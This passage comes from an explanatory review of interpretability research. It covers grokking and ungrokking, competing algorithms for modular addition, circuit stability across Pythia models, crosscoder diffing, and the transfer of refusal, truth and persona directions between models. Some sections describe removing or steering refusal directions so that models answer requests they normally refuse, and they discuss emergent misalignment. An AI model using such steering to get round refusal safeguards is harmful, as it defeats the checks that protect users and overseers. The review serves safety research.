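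Suppose, as an invented example, that the general circuit adds 50 units to the total loss and memorizing adds one unit per 40 examples. Memorizing then adds more than the general circuit once there are over 2,000 examples. With 4,000 examples, memorizing them all would add 100 units, so training could lower the total loss by moving weight to the general circuit. Grokking also requires that the general circuit be slower to learn, because otherwise the network would use it from the start. Varma and colleagues built a simple simulation with these conditions, and it grokked. It stopped grokking when they made the two circuits equally quick to learn or made the general one less efficient.

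The theory's main strength is that it predicted behavior nobody had reported. If a network has grokked and then trains further on a small enough part of its data, memorizing becomes more efficient again and the network should go back to it. Varma and colleagues observed this reversal, which they call ungrokking. Accuracy on the remaining pairs collapsed when the smaller dataset was below a threshold size, and the final accuracy didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay, as they had predicted. Further experiments gave similar results on other tasks.

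They also looked for semi-grokking, in which the two circuits are about equally efficient and the network ends up with middling accuracy. The theory allowed this but didn't strictly require it. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly showed it, including one that settled at 83% test accuracy. The small number doesn't count much against the theory, because the two circuits have to match closely in efficiency, which varies between runs. Still, the ungrokking result is much stronger support.

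Ungrokking also means that findings about the general algorithm can become obsolete. If a researcher had worked out the five frequencies, her explanation might no longer describe the network after more training on less data, even though the network would have become less capable. However, the theory is incomplete, because networks sometimes grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has another effect that also favours efficient circuits.

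### Different algorithms for the same task

Nanda and colleagues repeated their analysis on four more networks that differed only in their random starting point. All four used the same algorithm, but with different frequencies. One used $k$ = 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. The original network's frequencies therefore didn't apply to the others, but the explanation still held and the method for finding the frequencies still worked.

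In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the explanation to other tasks, including combining two reorderings of five objects. A network can represent each reordering as a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined reordering. Addition on a circle is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. Chughtai and colleagues report that all their networks used this general algorithm. But several sets of matrices work, and 50 networks with the same design and training data differed in which sets they learned and how many.

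*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found networks that did use different algorithms. The Clock is the paper's name for the method that Nanda and colleagues discovered. The alternative, the Pizza, also places numbers on a circle, but then averages the positions of $a$ and $b$ to get a point inside it. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the pizza that contains the midpoint. The method works poorly when the two numbers lie opposite each other, because their midpoint is then the centre whatever their sum. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The networks reduce such errors by using several circles at once.

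For a single frequency, the Pizza's score is the Clock's multiplied by an extra factor:

$$\text{score}(c) = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Modulo 7, the pairs 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all sum to 1. At the first frequency, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for each pair, while the Pizza gives it scores of 1, 0.62 and 0.22 respectively. Both algorithms choose the right answer, so a researcher has to look at the scores to tell them apart.

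A researcher could still choose the wrong explanation, because a formula can fit fairly well while describing an algorithm the model doesn't use. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in a network that uses the Pizza algorithm, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores, but the Clock formula still accounted for about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues could switch networks between the two algorithms by varying how much the attention weights depended on the input. Networks used the Pizza when this dependence was low and the Clock when it was higher, with a sharp change between them. Wider networks needed more input-dependent attention before they used the Clock. At some intermediate settings, widening the network alone could therefore change its algorithm from the Clock to the Pizza without any capability gain, since accuracy would be perfect either way.

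Their results also limit how widely the original finding applies. Nanda and colleagues found their algorithm in all five of the two-layer networks they analysed. Zhong and colleagues looked at networks they had trained to perfect accuracy, and found that only 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. The two groups used different training setups, so the results don't contradict each other. But most of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained used solutions that nobody had explained, even though the task was simple addition.

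### Could anyone have watched it happen?

The waves grew smoothly over thousands of epochs, so no single training step would have made a decoder useless. That might support the hope of researchers working on ELK to update a decoder after every small step. However, restricted and excluded loss depend on a list of frequencies that Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. Without that list, anyone watching the network at epoch 5,000 would have seen training and test losses that hardly changed.

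Nanda and colleagues mention a version of their measures that tries all 56 possible frequencies and so doesn't need the finished network. A researcher could use it to follow a new run as it happens, but she would still need to know that networks learn addition with waves, and she might miss the unexplained solutions that Zhong and colleagues found. Chughtai and colleagues found the same three phases, with some overlap, in a network that learned to combine reorderings. They had to work out the new algorithm before they could measure the phases, so the general method carried over only after researchers had repeated most of the original work. Nanda and colleagues also say that their measures can't predict when the jump will come.

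### From toy networks to language models

One condition for grokking is many passes through a limited set of examples, but language models usually train on most of their pretraining text about once. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on at least 60% of the possible pairs, the networks generalized immediately. A transformer that learned to add five-digit numbers from a constant supply of new examples showed no gap between training and test performance, but it grokked when they limited it to 700 examples. Pretraining is therefore less likely to build a large memorizing circuit and later remove it.

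In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorized once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low. To measure generalization, they briefly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on benchmark questions. They found no single jump across the whole model. But when they matched groups of training texts with similar questions, accuracy on the questions rose some time after the loss on the texts had levelled off, and the delay differed between groups.

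OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. After the model had memorized a set of texts, the routes that different texts took through the experts became more alike. Li and colleagues see this as a shift from memorizing individual texts to using knowledge that many texts share.

This is weak evidence that one mechanism replaced another. The researchers focused on questions that the model eventually answered correctly every time, and grouped them by when the consistently correct answers began, so a late rise in accuracy was partly built into the comparison. They also acknowledge that a model can have a low loss on a text before training on it, which isn't memorization in the usual sense. The routes show which experts processed a text but not which algorithm those experts ran. Barez and colleagues conclude that existing studies haven't shown that the quantitative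 results on grokking apply to large-scale pretraining.

Outside these toy tasks, there is more evidence for hidden progress than for one mechanism replacing another. Barez and colleagues describe a study of masked language models, which fill in missing words. In that study, attention patterns that follow grammar appeared before scores on a grammar test improved. In another study, circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was flat. Neither result shows that the models discarded an earlier mechanism.

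Aaditya Singh and colleagues found a clearer example of replacement in 2023 experiments that Varma and colleagues and Barez and colleagues both discuss. Small transformers trained on artificial sequences first learned to use examples in their context, with the help of induction heads. With more training, they came to rely on information stored in their weights instead, even as their training loss kept falling. Weight decay helped preserve the earlier ability. Findings about how those networks used context would have become outdated without any sudden gain in capability.

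These cases suggest that a new mechanism is likely to displace an old one when it makes the old one redundant. In modular addition, the general algorithm works for every pair the network had memorized, so storing the memorized answers uses weights for no benefit. Copying doesn't make word-pair statistics redundant, because most text isn't repeated. For the comparison in *Sharp Left Turn* to work, a coherent agent would have to handle everything the heuristics handled, more efficiently. It might not, since a simple rule for a common situation could be more efficient than planning.

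Even then, the change might not be sudden. Varma and colleagues point out that their explanation relies on two distinct groups of circuits with nothing in between. They expect realistic models to contain many kinds of circuits that differ in efficiency and learning speed, so a large model could replace its heuristics one at a time.

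## Do circuits and features stay the same as models grow and train longer?

In a network that only adds numbers, training can replace one method with a better one. A language model needs many abilities at once, so training might leave the mechanism for one ability unchanged while building others. Testing this requires models that differ only in size or length of training. The Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI come close, because every size was trained on the same data and has 154 public checkpoints. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training.

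### How a model chooses between two names

Their main example is a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". A model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, an older model from OpenAI, and Tigges and colleagues found a similar one in Pythia. It has three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before. In all but the smallest model with this circuit, duplicate-token heads help them.
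2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pass on which name that was and where it stood, so later heads attend to it less.
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and raise its score as the next word, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

To test whether a circuit was sufficient, the researchers ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the activations on every connection outside the circuit. The replacements came from a sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so the model would shift towards "John" if those connections mattered. The researchers looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. For example, if the full model scored "Mary" 4 points above "John", the circuit alone would need a lead of at least 3.2 points.

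They found circuits for three other tasks in the same way. The model had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, choose a pronoun that fits a name, and choose "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet".

### The heads changed but the algorithm didn't

The parts of these circuits appeared after similar amounts of training in models of very different sizes. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most models. Name-mover heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, at about the time the models learned to choose the right name. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn the tasks any sooner. On the task with two names, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned about as slowly as the one with 160 million.

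Individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 began acting as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. A label given to it at 10 billion tokens would have been wrong for the last 90% of training. Another head, which produced the next item in a sequence (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), lost this role late in training as a head in a later layer took over. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed.

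To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues calculated a share for each step of the name circuit:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of disrupting the expected heads}}{\text{effect of disrupting all heads that could feed the step}}$$

In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the known mechanisms' share of each step stayed fairly level once the circuit had formed, even when individual heads swapped roles. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads. If an unfamiliar mechanism had taken over a step, the known mechanism's share of that step would have fallen.

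This is good evidence that training didn't replace the algorithm, but it doesn't rule out smaller changes. At a share of 50%, unclassified heads accounted for half the effect, and a second mechanism could have developed among them.

The explanation also needed a correction when it was applied to Pythia instead of GPT-2. Copy-suppression heads made the right answer less likely in GPT-2 but more likely in Pythia. According to Tigges and colleagues, both names already have high scores by the time these heads act in Pythia, and the heads lower the score of whichever name has appeared most. The heads do much the same thing in both models, but removing them would help GPT-2 with this task and harm Pythia. An accurate description of what a component does can therefore apply to another model even when removing the component has a different effect there.

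Circuit size also tended to increase with model size, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. The bigger models seemed to divide each role among more heads rather than give heads more specialised roles. Switching off two or three heads might therefore disable an ability in a small model but barely affect it in a large one that uses the same algorithm.

The study's main limitation is that small models can already do all four tasks. All but the smallest models ended training with about the same performance, so the study tests whether the mechanisms behind old abilities persist, not how new abilities develop. It is still evidence against one version of the sharp-left-turn argument, in which a general method replaces a model's initial rules of thumb. If that had happened in this range, the old algorithm should have disappeared even for easy tasks. But Soares is mainly worried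 about what a system does after it gains abilities its predecessors lacked.

Tigges and colleagues say that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, may show different trends. They checked whether the algorithm stayed the same on only one task, the one with two names. The models they studied also shared a design and training data, both of which usually change in a developer's next model.

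### Features that last and features that matter

A head's type describes its general job but not which concepts it works with. Since 2024, researchers have used crosscoders to track those concepts. For *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), Ge, Shu and colleagues trained one crosscoder on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and others on Pythia-6.9B. A few features existed before training, when the weights were random, and slowly faded. Most of the rest began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, some abruptly and some gradually. In the smaller model, most of these new features lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints.

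That percentage is a share of checkpoints, and 20 of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 10,000. A feature that existed from the start until step 9,000 would cover 63% of the checkpoints but only 6% of training. But a feature that formed at step 1,000 had only 21 checkpoints left, so it had to survive almost to the end to pass 60%. So the result is stronger than it sounds, provided the crosscoder matched features across checkpoints correctly.

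The directions of these features turned sharply around step 1,000, to nearly right angles from where they had been. Most of the features had barely formed by then, so the earlier directions may have been little more than noise. The directions rotated slowly after that, and at the end of training they still resembled those from just after the turn. A probe trained on the model at step 5,000 would probably keep some of its accuracy on the finished model, though it might need adjusting.

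Features that formed later also tended to be more complex, according to ratings by the language model Claude Sonnet 4, but timing explained only about 10% of the variation in complexity. The overall pattern, in which a model keeps most of its features and adds rarer or more elaborate ones, still roughly matches what Michaud and colleagues' theory of separate skills predicts.

A feature can survive in a model that no longer uses it for the same task. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, estimated how much each feature contributed to subject–verb agreement at three checkpoints, then calculated the proportion of its total effect that fell at each:

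$$r_i^{(c)} = \frac{|E_i^{(c)}|}{\sum_{c'} |E_i^{(c')}|}$$

Here $E_i^{(c)}$ is the estimated effect of removing feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$. A feature with effects of 1, 1 and 8 would get values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so it matters mostly at the last checkpoint.

In Pythia-1B, accuracy on these sentences rose from about 50%, which is chance, to above 90% by 4 billion training tokens, then stayed level up to 286 billion. Many of the most important features mattered at both checkpoints, but many others mattered almost entirely at one of them. A feature that detected compound nouns, especially in scientific writing, had its whole effect at 4 billion tokens, and a feature that detected prepositions had 99% of its effect at 286 billion. Detectors for word fragments such as "-ans" tended to fade as detectors for grammatical categories grew stronger.

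Something similar happened in BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model. Early in training, it had a feature for main verbs that worked only in English. Later, more of its important features worked across languages, particularly those written in Latin script. The overlap between languages was much greater after 341 billion tokens of training than after 55 billion, although the model performed about equally well at both points. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, perhaps because their agreement rules are more complex.

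These changes count as partial reorganization because the models came to rely on different concepts for the same task. The changes happened without any jump in performance on that task. Some of the features listed as being behind agreement at 4 billion tokens would have been obsolete by the end of training, and nobody could have detected this from the accuracy curve. The evidence is weaker than for the name circuit, however, because Bayazit and colleagues looked at a single layer, labelled the features by hand and mostly estimated their effects from gradients instead of removing them one at a time.

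### Counting what is new

The most direct answer would be the percentage of features that an old and a new model share. Crosscoders seem able to measure this, but their training can bias the result upward. Suppose a crosscoder has room for one more feature. A shared concept would remove 3 units of error from each model, or 6 in total, while a concept found only in the new model would remove 5. Training would add the shared concept, even though the other one matters more to the new model.

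*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) found this bias when comparing Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. In an ordinary crosscoder, the 500 features most specific to Llama still had, on average, 11% of their strength in Qwen. On artificial data with known concepts, every type of crosscoder tested learned the concepts unique to one model later than the shared ones.

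The same bias could make features in Ge and colleagues' study look more lasting than they are. It probably doesn't explain the whole result, since their crosscoders reconstructed each checkpoint's activations about as well as sparse autoencoders trained on that checkpoint alone. A crosscoder that had missed many short-lived features should have reconstructed them less accurately.

To find differences more reliably, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of a crosscoder's features for concepts exclusive to one model. On the artificial data, this version found more of the unique concepts but usually produced more false positives. They chose the 5% themselves, so it doesn't measure how much the models differ. With 1% or 3%, they still found the most prominent differences but missed some of the finer ones.

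One feature exclusive to Qwen concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made the model produce propaganda, and weakening it made the model answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refused. In a separate comparison, the researchers found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which they hadn't known to look for. But most of the features they identified as exclusive to one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the narrower political features didn't reappear every time they retrained the crosscoder.

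"Exclusive" here means only that one model has a direction with no close linear counterpart in the other. Llama may also have the concept of alignment with the Party but represent it differently. If a developer compared a model with its successor this way, an exclusive feature would be worth investigating but wouldn't prove that the successor had learned a new concept.

The choice of dictionary can also make a larger model's concepts look newer than they are. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on Pythia-12B's activations for exam questions. They then rotated the activations of smaller Pythia models to fit Pythia-12B's and counted how many of the dictionary's concepts were active in each. Models with fewer than 200 million parameters had under 5% of the concepts, while the model with 410 million had about 95%.

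This apparent sudden arrival of a whole set of concepts could largely be an effect of the measurement. A small model that represented physics in its own way would seem to have no concept of physics, because the dictionary came from the largest model. The autoencoder also allowed only one active feature per question, so it didn't record a concept that was only slightly weaker than the strongest one.

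The proportion of active concepts also changed unexpectedly within a single model. In Pythia-12B, it fell by 32 percentage points between training steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps. Sawmya and colleagues mention reorganization as one possible reason. A temporary change in geometry seems more likely than the model forgetting so many subjects and relearning them so quickly, though the experiment can't distinguish the two.

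### Do better models converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that neural networks with different designs and training data represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, because they are all modelling the same reality. The idea resembles Wentworth's natural abstractions. If the hypothesis is right, a finding about one advanced model should help researchers understand another.

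Usama and Chang tested whether this similarity extends to reasoning, using 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.897 on hard questions, which at most four of 14 models got right, and 0.830 on easy ones, which at least ten got right. Mathematics was the exception, with scores of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. If models become alike because they represent reality accurately, the overall result should have been the reverse, with models most alike on questions they can answer.

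They explain the mathematics result by saying that arithmetic has few correct algorithms, so models that succeed must work alike. They offered this explanation only after seeing the result, and it fits poorly with the variety of solutions Zhong and colleagues found for simple addition.

They also compared early and late layers. For each model, they found the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly, and treated it as the point of decision. Similarity between models averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that findings about how models process input should carry over to other designs, but findings about reasoning circuits in late layers probably won't.

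The numbers don't support such a sharp boundary. A probe might predict success because a question looks easy, long before the model has settled on an answer. The signal was also weak, at least between models. Probes trained on one model correctly predicted whether another would succeed 66% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. The paper also reports a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision. Tigges and colleagues found name-mover heads, which do the last step of their circuit, in every model where they examined that circuit, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although those models all share a design.

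Usama and Chang also found that switching off a single attention head had a larger effect in some attention designs than in others. In four models that they classify as using standard multi-head attention, switching off the most influential head they tested changed 43% to 63% of answers. In two models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share some of their weights, it changed 20%. This comparison can't establish that the attention design caused the difference, because the six models come from different families and were tested on only 30 questions each. As Usama and Chang note, switching off a whole head also disrupts much more than its contribution to one answer. Still, a design that spreads work differently across heads could well make old circuit diagrams less useful.

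One objection to the Platonic hypothesis is that untrained models score even higher on CKA than trained ones. This is less damaging than it seems, because untrained networks haven't learned any concepts. Their higher scores show that CKA is a poor measure of how many concepts models share, not that models share fewer after training.

Another objection is that models may resemble each other because they learn from overlapping data. Usama and Chang cite other research to support this explanation. If it is right, future models that learn more from their own trial and error and less from human text might have less in common.

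Even if the hypothesis is true, old findings may not carry over. It predicts that two strong models will be alike, but not that a strong model will resemble the weaker one that came before it. If models converge on the same representation as they improve, each could end up very different from how it started. Findings would then transfer well between this year's leading models, while those from several years ago would become less and less useful.

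Comparing the same circuit in successive frontier models would test this most directly, but none of these studies makes that comparison. Researchers could look for the name circuit in three generations of a developer's best model and calculate the same shares that Tigges and colleagues used. They could then choose a task that only the newest model can do, trace its circuit, and check how many of the parts already existed in the older two. Outside researchers could try this on successive models with public weights, but only the developers have the necessary access to closed models.

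## Do directions for refusal, truth and persona survive from model to model?

Tracing a circuit through several models takes a lot of work, and researchers have done it mainly within one model family. Directions are easier to compare because researchers can translate a direction from one model and test it in another. Several papers from 2026 do this for refusal, truthfulness and character traits.

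Researchers usually find such a direction as in the earlier sentiment example, by subtracting one set of average activations from another:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

If the averages were (5, 2, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 2, 1) for harmless ones, $r$ would be (4, 0, 0), because the averages differ only in the first coordinate. A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so a good steering experiment also tries random directions of the same length. If those work equally well, the effect is not specific to $r$.

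### Carrying refusal between 11 models

The largest test of whether a refusal direction carries over is the one by Armstrong and colleagues. Their 11 chat models come from five families, have 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and form 110 ordered pairs. Mistral-7B rarely refuses anything, so it couldn't serve as a target for refusal, which left 100 pairs. For each pair they translated the first model's direction with a linear map and calculated how much of the second model's own effect it recovered:

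$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

For refusal, $E$ is the share of harmless prompts that the second model refuses, and $E_0$ is that share with no direction added. If $E_0$ is 2%, and the share rises to 82% with the model's own direction and to 42% with the translated one, recovery is 50%.

Recovery depended heavily on which prompts the researchers used to fit the map:

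| Prompts used to fit the map | Coverage score | Refusal steering recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems only | 0.46 | 2% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 0.88 | 54% |
| The same, plus harmful and harmless prompts from other collections | 0.96 | 88% |
| The same, plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts | 0.97 | 102% |

The result slightly exceeds 100% because of how the researchers scaled the activations. Random directions, including some that they passed through the same map, recovered at most 1%, so the effect comes from the refusal direction itself rather than from changing the activations in just any direction.

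For example, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B to name three jobs related to computer programming while adding a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B. The model listed the jobs as usual when the map was built from ordinary questions alone, but refused when the map's data also included harmful and harmless prompts.

Differences in size hardly mattered. A refusal direction translated from the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, to the far more capable Llama-3.1-70B was 101% as effective as the larger model's own direction. A direction translated the other way was 96% as effective as the smaller model's own. A researcher who had studied refusal only in the small model could therefore have used the finding in the large one. This is some of the best evidence that a capability gain can leave the representation of a behaviour largely intact.

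### Why the map's data matter

Arithmetic problems are all about equally harmless. A map fitted only on them has no way to learn where the second model represents harm, even if both models represent it in the same way. Armstrong and colleagues measure this with a coverage score:

$$c = \frac{\lVert \delta S_\lambda \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}, \qquad S_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top X$$

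Here $\delta$ is the direction in the first model, $X$ holds that model's activations on the map's training prompts (with their average subtracted), and $\lambda$ is a penalty that keeps the map's numbers small. If the activations vary by an amount $s$ along some axis, the map keeps a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the part of $\delta$ along that axis.

Suppose a refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), where the first axis reflects the topic of a request and the second its harmfulness. The penalty is 1, and the training prompts vary by 99 in topic but not at all in harmfulness. The map keeps 99% of the topic component and none of the harmfulness component, so coverage is 0.59. If the researchers add prompts that vary by 19 in harmfulness, the map also keeps 95% of the harmfulness component, and coverage rises to 0.96.

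Armstrong and colleagues proved that if two models correspond linearly wherever the map has data, the angle $\theta$ between the translated direction and the second model's own direction satisfies, on average over random noise,

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

where $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. With $\kappa = 1$, a coverage of 0.88 allows an error of up to 28 degrees, while 0.995 allows only about 6. In their experiments, maps with a coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of refusal steering on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

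The score helps researchers interpret a failed translation. If coverage was low, the failure is weak evidence about the new model, because the map was fitted without the data it needed. If coverage was high and the direction worked in the old model, the failure is evidence that the new model does something different. Armstrong and colleagues found that maps fitted on one subject did worse on most other subjects than guessing the average activation. The problem was missing data rather than a difference in how the models organize those subjects, since a single map fitted on all nine subjects did about as well as nine separate ones.

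A similar gap could explain a result in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), which transferred vectors that steer which language a model writes in from Gemma-2-9B to Gemma-2-2B. For Bulgarian, the smaller model's own vector worked 31% of the time and the transferred one 1%. Vectors for languages common in web text transferred better. A map trained on little Bulgarian text may have lost most of the vector, even if both models represent the language similarly.

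Coverage alone can't reveal reorganization, though. Researchers calculate it almost entirely from the old model, so it could be just as high if the new model represented harm in a completely different way. It also didn't predict which pairs of models would transfer refusal best with a given type of map.

All 11 models came out in 2024, so the study compares contemporary models of different sizes rather than successive generations. For refusal, translation saved no work, because a direction built in the new model from the same 16 prompts of each kind had 97% of the native effect. Translation did save work for sentiment, where a probe translated with 10 unlabelled reviews was 9 percentage points more accurate than one built in the new model from 10 labelled reviews.

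### When random directions work as well

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, got a less encouraging result. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of models to behave badly in many situations after training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code. Syed trained four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters this way, then subtracted their average activations before training from those after it to get a misalignment direction. Syed measured misalignment by counting how many of 115 prompts unrelated to coding got a reply containing code, which is much narrower than the usual meaning of the word.

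Subtracting a model's own direction cut the number of such replies by 21 to 51. Random directions did almost nothing in three of the four models, and the result was borderline in the fourth. Syed then translated the directions between models. The translated direction helped in 6 of 12 pairs, sometimes a lot. Qwen's direction, for example, reduced Llama's count from 79 to 33. But in all six pairs, some type of control direction had at least half as much effect, so the benefit may have had nothing to do with misalignment.

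Random directions had little effect in the tests within one model but a large effect in the tests between models. Syed's explanation is that the second model was sensitive to being disturbed, but the size of the push may also be part of the reason. A random direction contains no information from another model, so the pushes between models were probably larger. Each control had the same length as the vector it was compared with, so this would apply to both.

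Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by applying every direction at the same strength. They also tried to make models refuse harmless requests, which is harder to cause by accident than the loss of an odd habit. Syed seems to have fitted each map on the 115 test prompts, far too few to cover a space with more than a thousand dimensions. The result still shows that a translation can look successful without transferring anything specific, but it doesn't show that the four models represent misalignment differently. As Syed points out, Jiralerspong and Bricken didn't include such controls when they transferred a direction for sycophancy (flattering the user) between Llama and Qwen.

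Agarwal's *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) is hard to interpret for a similar reason. It reports that steering succeeded 71.0% of the time with translated directions, 68.0% with the models' own directions, and 65.7% in a baseline condition. With only five models, the difference between translated directions and the models' own wasn't statistically significant. The models' own directions also barely beat the baseline, so we can learn little about translation from the comparison.

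### One control for refusal, several directions

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* complicates the 2024 claim by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction mediates refusal. The directions it found for different types of refusal typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Removing the direction for safety refusals almost eliminated those refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in some other categories, such as incomplete questions or tasks they couldn't perform. When the researchers broke the directions down with sparse autoencoders, they found a core of features common to many types of refusal and others specific to one type.

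Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, looked for the common core with more closely matched prompts. A model might decline to find a nonexistent person's phone number because it can't know the answer, and decline to find a real person's private number because that would be harmful. The researchers wrote 213 sets of four prompts, each with one prompt of each kind and a nearly identical harmless version of each. In three models, and in versions of them with extra refusal training, the two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they were closest. That is an angle of about 37 to 46 degrees, while two random directions in such a large space would be close to perpendicular.

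The overlap is asymmetric. Probes trained on safety refusals recognised refusals from ignorance with 80% to 86% accuracy, while probes trained on ignorance recognised safety refusals only 58% to 63% of the time. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then represents the reason in later layers. They found the same strong alignment in two newer models.

Wang and Miehling (2026) report in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that one dimension is enough to control safety refusals, but that several distinct directions work about equally well. For refusals in general, even five dimensions together did not reliably control them. The word "single" in the original claim was therefore too strong.

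The extra directions were already present in models that Arditi and colleagues had studied, so they don't show that newer models have reorganized. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tested three models, and two of them, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, were among the 13 in the earlier study. The original experiments missed the extra directions because they covered only harmful requests.

This pattern could still end if developers trained their models differently. Coalson and Hong report in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) that further training can make a model base its refusals on several independent directions. The earlier finding would then be wrong about that model, even though the training hadn't made it more capable.

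### Truth at different scales

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that language models have a direction separating true statements from false ones. Armstrong and colleagues computed a related direction from 50 multiple-choice questions by subtracting the average activations for the wrong answers from those for the right ones. They tested it by using it to choose answers to new questions. The table compares these answers with each model's ordinary choice, the answer it gives the highest probability per token. TruthfulQA is a test of popular misconceptions, and ARC is a set of school science questions.

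| Model | TruthfulQA: ordinary choice | TruthfulQA: direction | ARC: ordinary choice | ARC: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30% | 73% | 37% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 78% | 53% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41% | 81% | 58% | 82% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 39% | 72% | 52% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43% | 82% | 64% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 47% | 85% | 64% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29% | 66% | 45% | 49% |
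| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 71% | 52% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45% | 84% | 58% | 93% |

The direction works on TruthfulQA at every model size and improves moderately with scale. The strong result for a model with 1 billion parameters is a little suspicious, because the direction may partly pick up how the test words its true answers. The researchers built the direction from other questions in the same test.

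On ARC, the direction is little or no better than the ordinary choice in the two smallest models, but it works well in the largest. Small models may have learned too little science for any direction to separate right answers from wrong ones, so they don't necessarily lack a concept of truth.

Directions also translated unreliably from these small models. Even when the map's data included suitable prompts, ARC directions from the two smallest models recovered between −25% and 89% of the larger models' own improvement, while directions from every model with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered 86% or more. An old finding may carry over poorly if the old model barely had the relevant ability, even if nothing was later rebuilt.

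The choice of prompts mattered here too. Although the ordinary questions used to build the general map included 600 from ARC, the map recovered only 16% of the improvement. The direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer, but the map was built from questions alone. Adding unlabelled answers raised recovery to 88%.

Truth directions don't seem to depend on a model having been trained as an assistant. When Armstrong and colleagues transferred the TruthfulQA direction between four base models and the chat models, it recovered 97% or more on average. They couldn't run the same test for refusal because base models don't refuse reliably.

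### Character traits

A chat model's persona is the character it presents, including traits such as honesty, flattery or arrogance. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, built directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites, including personality traits and honesty versus deception. For each pair, other language models wrote 1,000 short stories showing one side and 1,000 showing the other. The researchers compared average activations in the base and chat versions of Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

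The researchers used the chat models to search user conversations, and the base models to search web pages, for natural examples of each concept. In every family, each of the 1,036 directions yielded at least one example that a separate language model confirmed, and more than 900 yielded at least 64 in one of the two collections. Adding the directions also changed what the chat models wrote. Qwen3-8B, for example, described itself as "the ultimate genius" when pushed towards overclaiming.

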